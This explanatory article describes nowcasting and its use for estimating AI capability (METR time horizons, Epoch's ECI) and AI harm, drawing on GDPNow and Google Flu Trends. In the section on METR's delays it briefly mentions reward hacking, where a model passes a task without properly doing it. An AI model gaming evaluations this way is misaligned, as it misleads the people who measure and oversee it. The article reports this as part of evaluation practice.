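# Nowcasting AI capability and AI harm from early indicators

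## What nowcasting is and how a nowcast is judged

Nowcasting means estimating the present or very recent value of something while its official measurement is still missing or incomplete. Economists nowcast a quarter's economic growth because the statistical office doesn't report it until weeks after the quarter ends. Epidemiologists nowcast how many people are ill this week because reports from doctors and laboratories take time to reach the health authorities. A nowcast is based on evidence that arrives sooner, such as factory surveys or early case counts, and on how that evidence was related to the official figure in the past.

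Nowcasting can be applied to both the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm it causes. AI capability is which tasks AI systems can complete, how long or difficult those tasks are, and how reliably the systems complete them. Specialist organisations publish summary measures of capability, such as METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but a new model is often in use before its score is published. AI harm is the damage that follows from the development, use or failure of AI systems, such as an injury in a self-driving car crash or savings lost to a scam caller using a cloned voice. Such events are discovered late, and some are never discovered.

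### The definition, and what it leaves out

A nowcast needs a target series, meaning the official or authoritative series that the nowcaster wants to anticipate. Write y(t) for its value in period t, and Ω(v) for everything known on date v: past values of the target, plus whatever early indicators have come out by then. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, the paper by three central-bank economists that gave the method its modern form, define the nowcast as the expected value of the target given that information and a model M:

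nowcast of y(t) on date v = E[ y(t) | Ω(v) ; M ]

This is a nowcast because period t has already begun and nobody has yet published its official value. Giannone and colleagues use the term only for estimates made within the quarter. Everyday usage also includes estimates made in the weeks between the end of the quarter and the official release. This broader sense is more useful for AI, where the event is often over (a company has released its model) but hasn't yet been measured.

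Suppose a company releases a model on Monday, and METR will publish its time horizon some weeks later. Estimating that horizon on Tuesday from the benchmark scores in the company's announcement is nowcasting. Estimating the horizon of the best model a year from now is forecasting, because the thing to be measured does not exist yet. A hindcast runs the method on a past case with a known answer. For example, an analyst could estimate the horizon of a 2024 model using only the scores that were public in its first week, then compare the estimate with the horizon METR later published.

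Trend extrapolation is easier to confuse with nowcasting. The analyst draws a line through the horizons of earlier models and reads off the value for today's date. The result may be quite accurate, but it uses no evidence about Monday's model, so it would have been the same if the company had released a much worse one. An early-warning alarm gives a yes or no, whereas a nowcast estimates a quantity. For example, a fraud team might adopt a rule of opening an investigation in any week with more than fifty reports of voice-cloning scams. The rule can work well even if no one knows how many scams took place. Its users count missed and false alarms rather than measuring the size of an error.

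In practice, nowcasting overlaps with forecasting, because most working nowcasts use small forecasts to fill in the months for which an indicator is still missing.

### Where the method comes from

Central banks set interest rates with incomplete data on the current economy. Before the 2000s, their staff usually combined judgement with "bridge equations", small regressions that link one or a few monthly series to quarterly gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Giannone and colleagues wanted to use everything the staff looked at, which for the United States was about 200 monthly series published in 35 separate releases. This was difficult because a regression on 200 series has far too many coefficients for the available data, and because the series end at different dates, which creates what they call a "jagged edge" in the most recent months.

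To handle the large number of series, they compressed them into two common factors, which are underlying movements that most of the series share, and regressed GDP growth on those factors. To handle the jagged edge, they used the Kalman smoother, an algorithm that updates an estimate as each observation arrives and gives missing observations no weight. The nowcast can then be updated with every release, and the economist can see how much each release has reduced the uncertainty.

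That bookkeeping showed that the release with the largest effect was a small block dominated by a survey of businesses around Philadelphia, because it was the first to contain information about the current month. Industrial production, a much more solid statistic, added nothing by the time it arrived. This matters well beyond GDP, since an indicator that moves perfectly with an earlier one adds no new information.

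The best-known public nowcast in the United States is GDPNow, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run since 2011. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), the model estimates 13 components of GDP separately, largely with bridge equations, and adds them up much as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the official statistical agency, does. The nowcast changes six or seven times a month as data come in. Nobody adjusts the result by hand, and the bank does not change the code between the first nowcast of a quarter and the release of the official figure. Freezing the code removes the temptation to tune the model towards the answer the bank expects.

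Disease surveillance uses nowcasting for a different reason. Health authorities count cases, but late reports keep raising the count for recent weeks, so the newest figures are always too low. Epidemiologists either correct the partial count for the usual reporting delay or look for a faster proxy, such as search engine queries.

### The simplest model, with numbers

The simplest nowcast is a regression of the target on one indicator that arrives earlier:

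y = a + b·x + error

This example uses invented numbers. An authoritative test of AI models takes months to run, while each developer publishes its model's result on a quick test on release day. Five models, listed in order of release, have scores on both tests.

| Model | Quick test (x) | Authoritative test (y) | Fitted y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 22 | 21 | +1 |
| B | 50 | 28 | 29 | −1 |
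| C | 60 | 38 | 37 | +1 |
| D | 70 | 42 | 45 | −3 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 53 | +2 |

The least-squares line has the smallest sum of squared errors. The averages are 60 for x and 37 for y. The products of each model's differences from the two averages add up to 800, and the squared differences in x add up to 1,000. So b = 800/1,000 = 0.8, and a = 37 − 0.8 × 60 = −11. If model F scores 90 on the quick test, its nowcast on the authoritative test is −11 + 0.8 × 90 = 61.

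The error band takes a little more work. The squared errors in the table sum to 16. Dividing by 3 (five models less the two coefficients) and taking the square root gives a typical error of 2.31 points. For a new model the standard error is larger:

2.31 × √(1 + 1/5 + (90 − 60)²/1,000) = 2.31 × √2.1 ≈ 3.35

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual models around the line, the 1/5 for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, which grows with distance from the average. With so few models, the multiplier for a 95% band is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The band is therefore 61 ± 10.7, or roughly 50 to 72.

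This band is wide for data that lie so close to a line, partly because model F scored higher on the quick test than any model in the regression. If F had scored 60, the band would have been about ±8. Leading AI models tend to be in F's position. More seriously, the formula is valid only if the straight line continues to 90 and a point on the quick test means the same for F as it did for A to E. If F's developer had trained it on questions like those in the quick test, the nowcast would be too high and the band would not reflect the error.

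### How a nowcast is judged

If model F scores 64 on the authoritative test, the nowcast of 61 missed by 3 points. Whether that is good depends on how well simpler methods would have done. The nowcast was better than repeating the last known score, 55, which would have missed by 9 points. But it was worse than adding the average gain of 8.25 points per model to that score, which gives 63.25 and misses by less than one point.

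Statisticians call these two naive rules a random walk without drift and a random walk with drift. Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, a review of the field, treats the random walk as the minimal benchmark and notes that it is often competitive when a series is highly persistent. AI capability has gone up for years, so the version without drift is far too easy to beat. A nowcast of capability should be compared with the version with drift, and over many models, since one correct or incorrect nowcast proves very little.

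Even good nowcasts can fail this comparison. In the first month of a quarter, Giannone and colleagues' model did worse than the assumption that GDP grows at a constant rate. It did better only after the employment report came out early in the second month, providing the first hard data about the quarter in progress. For later quarters, neither the model nor a survey of professional forecasters improved on constant growth. Most of a nowcast's value seems to come in periods when the trend breaks. The New York Fed's nowcasting model has at best matched the historical average during expansions, but in recessions it has cut the mean squared error by about 90%.

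A second requirement concerns vintage, the version of a data series as it stood on a given date. The choice of vintage can change which nowcast looks more accurate, as it did for American growth in the third quarter of 2026. In mid-September GDPNow stood at an annual rate of 5.1%, well above other nowcasts, as the economist Menzie Chinn noted (Chinn (2026), in *GDPNow Goes Gangbusters*). On the eve of the official release it was near 3.2%, according to the economist Jeremy Horpedahl in EconoTimes' *Horpedahl Puts U.S. Third-Quarter 2026 GDP Growth Near 3.2%* (2026). The next day, 29 October, the BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave 3.4%. As one would hope, the late nowcast was closer, missing by about 0.2 points compared with 1.7 for the September one. On 25 November the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure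 to 4.3%. Against that vintage, the late nowcast missed by about 1.1 points and the September one by only 0.8.

The September nowcast was probably lucky. Still, the ranking of the two nowcasts has reversed although neither changed, and another official revision is due on 23 December. The nowcaster therefore has to name the vintage of the target in advance; the Atlanta Fed scores GDPNow against the first official estimate. Vintage also matters for the inputs, because a test on indicators that the statistical office has since corrected uses information that no one had at the time. Giannone and colleagues reproduced the calendar of releases but used figures as they stood in March 2005, so they call their exercise "pseudo" real time. Their results did not change qualitatively when they used the original vintages of GDP, but that check left the 200 indicators in their revised form.

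The test must also be out of sample, meaning that the model is fitted without the case it is used to predict. In the table above, the line passes within 3 points of every model because it was fitted to those same models by least squares. Giannone and colleagues measured their model's uncertainty both ways. In sample, the model appeared useful from the first release of the quarter. For the out-of-sample test, they re-estimated the coefficients each month from 1995 to 2004 on the information then available. In that test, nowcasts made in the first month of a quarter were worse than the naive rule.

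The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow has as long a public record as any nowcast. From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, its final nowcasts missed the first official estimate by 0.77 percentage points on average. The root-mean-squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 1.17. The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters. Both became much less accurate when the pandemic began. GDPNow's average miss was about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 from then until May 2022, according to the Atlanta Fed (2022), while that of economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey rose from about 0.5 to 1.7. An error band based on the pre-pandemic misses would have been much too narrow for the later period. Large misses still occur. In April 2026 the first official estimate of first-quarter growth was 2.0%,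 which was 0.8 points above a nowcast made one day earlier (Atlanta Fed, 2026).

### Google Flu Trends

Nowcasting assumes that the indicator keeps its relation to the target. Google Flu Trends is the standard warning about what happens when it doesn't. It used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits due to flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, typically published the target series about two weeks late, while Google's estimates were available almost at once.

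The engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they share a season with the flu. The engineers found some of these, including searches about high school basketball, and removed them by hand. The remaining terms still tracked winter as well as flu, and the service missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal season. Google revised the model that year.

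The revised version of Google Flu Trends failed more gradually. In the 2011–12 season it overshot the CDC's figures by more than 50%, and in February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Between August 2011 and September 2013 it was too high in 100 weeks out of 108. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause than alarming press coverage, which may have led healthy people to search for flu in the winter of 2012–13 but cannot explain two years of overestimates. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could produce more flu-related searches from the same amount of flu, but the model's coefficients stayed the same.

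Google's estimates also did worse than a simple baseline, which is more damaging than the famous doubling. A projection from the CDC's own late figures, adjusted for the season, had a mean absolute error of 0.311 in the test period, against 0.486 for Google's estimates. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better picture of current flu than Google's supposedly live estimates. The searches were still useful, since a model that combined them with the late CDC data and corrected for its own recent errors brought the error down to 0.232. Google's errors were so regular, with each week's error predicting the next, that routine recalibration would have caught much of the problem.

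Researchers drew different lessons from the episode. Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze work on flu surveillance through Twitter. In a reply to them titled *Twitter*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) agreed that the faults of Google Flu Trends are not inherent in the use of such data. They remained critical of the service itself, and titled their evaluation of its 2013–14 season "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick". The narrower reading seems right, given how well the combined model did. An informal indicator can add to an official series, provided that somebody keeps checking it against that series, because without such checks nobody would have known that Google's estimates had drifted.

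### Nowcasting AI incidents

Nowcasts of AI harm are hard to check. GDPNow's estimates can be compared with an official GDP figure every quarter. The nearest equivalent for harm is a database of AI incidents, and its eventual totals depend on what people notice and choose to report.

Sean McGregor heads the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database. He discussed nowcasting in a talk titled *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), given on 14 May 2026 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The database then held 6,173 reports, collected over eight years. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. McGregor presented a project that treats these reports as an epidemiologist would treat cases of a disease, using deepfakes as an example, and concluded: "Nowcasting is possible! But also super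 hard..."

Other parts of the talk help explain the second half of that verdict. "AI incident" covers attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse of them, and accidents, and each type becomes known in a different way. Companies readily share information about security flaws. They also need records of accidents to improve their products, but those records can be used against them in a product-liability case, which makes collecting them politically awkward. Misuse, in McGregor's words, is "approaching an infinity". A regression that combined the three types would estimate an average of different relationships, and that average would change whenever the mix of incidents changed.

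McGregor was more hopeful about estimating the direction of change, which is a more modest target. Self-driving cars, for example, are becoming more widespread, so exposure (the amount of opportunity for harm) is rising, while the harm they do per mile is falling. An analyst can establish both trends without knowing the number of crashes to within a few per cent. McGregor concluded of a classification scheme built on such judgements: "We can do this at great scale and impact!"

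## The official measures of AI capability and why they arrive late

No government publishes an official figure for AI capability, so a nowcaster has to choose a target series from the measures that researchers produce. The main candidates are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The time horizon is easier to interpret than the ECI because its unit, hours of human work, has a meaning outside AI testing.

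With that choice, a capability nowcast has a narrow target, which is the time horizon METR will publish for a given model on a given set of tasks at a given success rate. The nowcast can eventually be checked against that published figure, whereas no definitive answer ever arrives for how capable the model is overall. How much the horizon reveals about overall capability is disputed.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

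METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The easiest are factual questions that a programmer can answer in seconds, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. In one task that takes about eight hours, the goal is to write special code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Each task comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer that returns a pass or a fail.

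METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

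Next, the AI system attempts every task several times. Only passes and fails count. The time the AI takes is irrelevant, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours. METR finally fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the system passes a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 when p is 80%. The coefficient α is higher for a more able system, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to 0 and solving for t gives the 50% horizon, 2^(α/β). Setting it to 1.386 gives the 80% horizon, 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

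The tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, each with one to 20 tasks, according to a research note by METR (2026). METR gives tasks from large families less weight in the fit because 20 variants of one problem provide less information than 20 separate problems.

### One reading with numbers

In August 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR fits the curve to the model's passes and fails on the whole suite to get the two coefficients, but anyone can calculate them from these two horizons.

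In base-2 logarithms, 137 minutes is 7.098 and 25 minutes is 4.644, a difference of 2.454 doublings. The log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.386 as task length falls from 137 to 25 minutes, so β = 1.386/2.454 ≈ 0.565. Then α = 0.565 × 7.098 ≈ 4.01. For a one-hour task, the log-odds are 4.01 − 0.565 × log₂ 60 ≈ 0.67, which is a 66% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the chance is 26%.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others. METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

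The 80% reading is not a second, independent measurement either, because both readings come from the same two coefficients. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, set out this and other limitations in a note for METR (2026). A model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the curve becomes flatter. The formula would also give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR does not publish such figures, which would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

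### Why the figure is late, or missing

The roughly 1,000 runs that METR needs to evaluate one model could in principle finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first arrange access and try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and relays its actions and their results. During the main test, runs often have to restart because the infrastructure or a task breaks. Afterwards, people review the runs that may contain reward hacking, in which the model gets a passing score without doing the task properly.

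The wait after a release varies a good deal. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026, the same month it was released. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had come out about two months before Opus 4.6, but METR did not add it until 4 February. Some models never get a figure. As of its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one, and METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

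That update, on 8 May, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with the label "early". When METR measures an early version, a nowcaster has to decide whether to estimate the capability of that version or of the one people later use. METR then left the chart unchanged for months. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still described it as ending with Mythos, and METR's next large capability report did not appear until 20 November. For half a year, anyone who wanted a time horizon for a newer model on the same scale had to estimate it.

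Models that companies use only internally are harder still to track, because METR adds a model to the series once it is public. METR does sometimes get access to non-public information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access but had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it did not want to help other AI developers move faster. Nowcasters outside the company therefore have little evidence with which to check the published conclusions.

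### When the best models outgrow the test

METR also has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the 1.1 suite take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. On its results page it labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Under the formula, a model with a true horizon of 12 hours and the same β as GPT-5 would pass about 32% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite still contains work that it usually fails. A model with the same β and a horizon of 60 hours would pass about 64% of them. Its curve would reach 50% at a length for which METR has no tasks, so the published figure would be an extrapolation.

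Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this point. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval covers 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress at the pace METR has since reported. Joel Becker, also of METR, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from the 14.5 hours he remembered to something like 8 or 20 hours (Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

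Such a wide interval is a bigger problem for a nowcaster than delay, because it makes a nowcast's accuracy hard to judge. GDPNow's errors are informative because the first official estimate of GDP is fairly exact. But nowcasts of eight hours and 40 hours for Opus 4.6 would both have fallen inside METR's interval, so the official result could not have shown which was better.

Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. Under the original suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the 1.1 suite reduced that to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to take part.

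### The same models, measured again

The target also moves after publication. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original estimates. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a scorer was faulty. It had also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It measured 14 of the earlier 33 models again, and some of the results changed a lot:

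| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Horizon under 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but the later GPT-4 version's new value of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval, which began at 4.0 minutes. The new software explains only a small part of the changes. METR attributes most of them to the different tasks and random variation between runs.

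METR's revised figures are lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. GPT-5 was four doublings ahead of the later GPT-4 version on the old figures and is nearly six ahead on the new ones. The estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89 for models released since the start of 2024, and from 165 to 131 for models released since 2023. Over the full period from 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the pre-2023 models and reused their old values.

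A nowcast of 150 minutes for GPT-5's horizon, made on the day of its release, would have been 9% too high against the August 2025 vintage and 30% too low against the January 2026 vintage. Multiplying old values by a constant does not solve the problem, because the new scale also seems to stretch the differences between models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, compared the two versions on seven models and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the stretch is probably real but its size is very uncertain. By Costa's calculation, detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models measured under both versions.

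METR also made a smaller correction on 3 March 2026, when it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. This probably explains why Becker remembered 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 when the page showed about 12.

### METR's position in November 2026

METR's position is that AI capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

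A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the 89 days METR had estimated in January for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023. The tasks are different, so the three figures do not show whether progress slowed down or sped up. A nowcast based on trend alone would depend heavily on the doubling time its author picked, since an 89-day doubling time gives 4.1 doublings in a year and a 131-day doubling time gives 2.8.

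The new report also includes work that a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Still, a nowcast of the 27-hour figure estimates performance only on checkable tasks, and the gap between performance on those and on hard-to-score tasks may be large.

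### Does the horizon measure capability?

METR's own research gives plenty of reason to doubt that the horizon measures general capability. It found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have a definite right answer, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that change. Kwa adds that companies train their models on tasks like these, which a program can grade. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies have for training, which is hard.

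Tests on actual work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had inferred those horizons from ECI scores, so the ratios reflect conversion error as well as a difference in the kind of work. Conversion error alone seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap, though, and the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own caveats.

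Another complaint is that the measure relies on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Because METR had published the topics of these tasks, a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six-year trend and on similar trends in other datasets. This defends the trend well, but it does not help someone who needs to know the horizon of a single model.

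METR's formula assumes that each doubling of t, the time a task takes a human, makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), the same for all 26 AI systems in the data, and fitted its shape to the results. The curve was close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

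Nguyen and Fithian checked that the curve was not merely fitting noise by estimating it on four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 of the accuracy measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval. The two methods nearly agreed on the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

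They also estimated each system's general ability on the suite without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the improved horizons they had estimated. METR's horizons may thus be a sound measure of a system's ability on these tasks, though the minutes should not be taken too literally.

Costa's audit covers the public record as a whole, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the sample had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model. A forecaster who wants to predict horizons from compute therefore has only seven data points. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results, and Costa argues that measurements from one programme are not independent replications.

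Both findings depend somewhat on how Costa built the sample. None of its 35 open-weight systems (those anyone can download) has a METR horizon, yet METR's update log lists several, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The 52 results also appear to cover only 26 systems, each with a 50% and an 80% reading from the same curve. The concentration is still real. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, no second long-running series of time horizons exists that would reveal it.

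A more radical argument is that AI capability has no good y-axis. A chart can show that progress is exponential, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, only if equal distances on its scale represent equal differences in capability. Test scores do not provide such a scale, since a pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Hours have a true zero and can be doubled, but the data cannot show whether capability should be measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale of hours. METR's estimate was 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 720 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If capability were proportional to hours, that one step would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, it would be 1.2 doublings.

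The exponential curve could reflect how long tasks take people. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, an AI system that improves by the same amount each year will show exponential growth when its ability is measured in hours of human work. On this view, METR can tell which of two models is better but not by how much.

Kwa defends the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people, and thinks the long-run doubling rate matters more than any one model's value. In a November 2026 blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as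 large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

A nowcaster can accept most of the y-axis argument, because the target is the number METR will publish, however well that number measures capability in general. The argument does affect how to score the nowcast. Errors measured in hours would make the newest models dominate any average, so it is better to measure them in doublings. A nowcast of six hours for a model that METR puts at 12 hours is off by one doubling, as is a nowcast of one hour for a model at two hours. But a doubling does not always correspond to the same difference in ability. Between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat, a slight difference in ability corresponds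 to a large difference in the horizon. Hindcasts on models from the GPT-4 period fall in that range, so they may be a poor guide to the same method's accuracy at ten hours.

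## Predicting a missing score from other benchmarks

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on several benchmarks the same day, but METR's time horizon comes weeks later or not at all. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the early scores can help predict the missing horizon. In the most formal kind of capability nowcast, the analyst first combines a model's published scores into a single index, then converts the index into a time horizon using a regression on models that already have both.

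The two-step idea is older than today's indices. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues working with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared six methods. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a chess-style Elo rating based on people's votes between two models' answers, and derived the benchmark score from that. The paper tested the methods in hindcasts on 38 models, then used release date to predict Elo rating, and Elo rating to predict benchmark scores. It forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was good, but the method only extrapolates a trend,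 while newer methods use the model's own scores.

### From many benchmarks to one number

The ECI is based on item response theory, a statistical framework that education researchers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. A pupil who gets half the questions right on a hard exam may be abler than one who gets 80% on an easy one, so the theory estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the exams together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to AI:

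score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models far below that point score close to zero and models far above it score close to 100%, so a benchmark can only distinguish between models whose capability is near its difficulty, as Epoch AI explains in its summary of the method.

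Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5, 2.51 for o3 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 73%, 61% and 4%. The formula can also be used to estimate capability from a score. If a new model scores 80% on this benchmark, the log-odds of that score are 1.386 and the model's capability is 2.4 + 1.386/4 ≈ 2.75. If the model also scores 30% on a harder invented benchmark, with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 2, that score alone implies a capability of 3.0 − 0.847/2 ≈ 2.58. No single capability fits both scores exactly, and the one with the smallest sum of squared errors is about 2.70.

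In practice nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' capabilities, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Many sets of values fit such data equally well. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. So they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

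Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian model for fitting the index. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new version has better-justified uncertainty estimates. But its results depend on how it handles perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement matters because the log-odds are 4.6 for a score of 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. It will matter more as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

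Anthropic's AECI uses the same method but adds the company's internal benchmarks. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has included the AECI in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. It also uses the AECI to look for acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic publishes the values only as points on a chart, so outsiders have to read them off the image.

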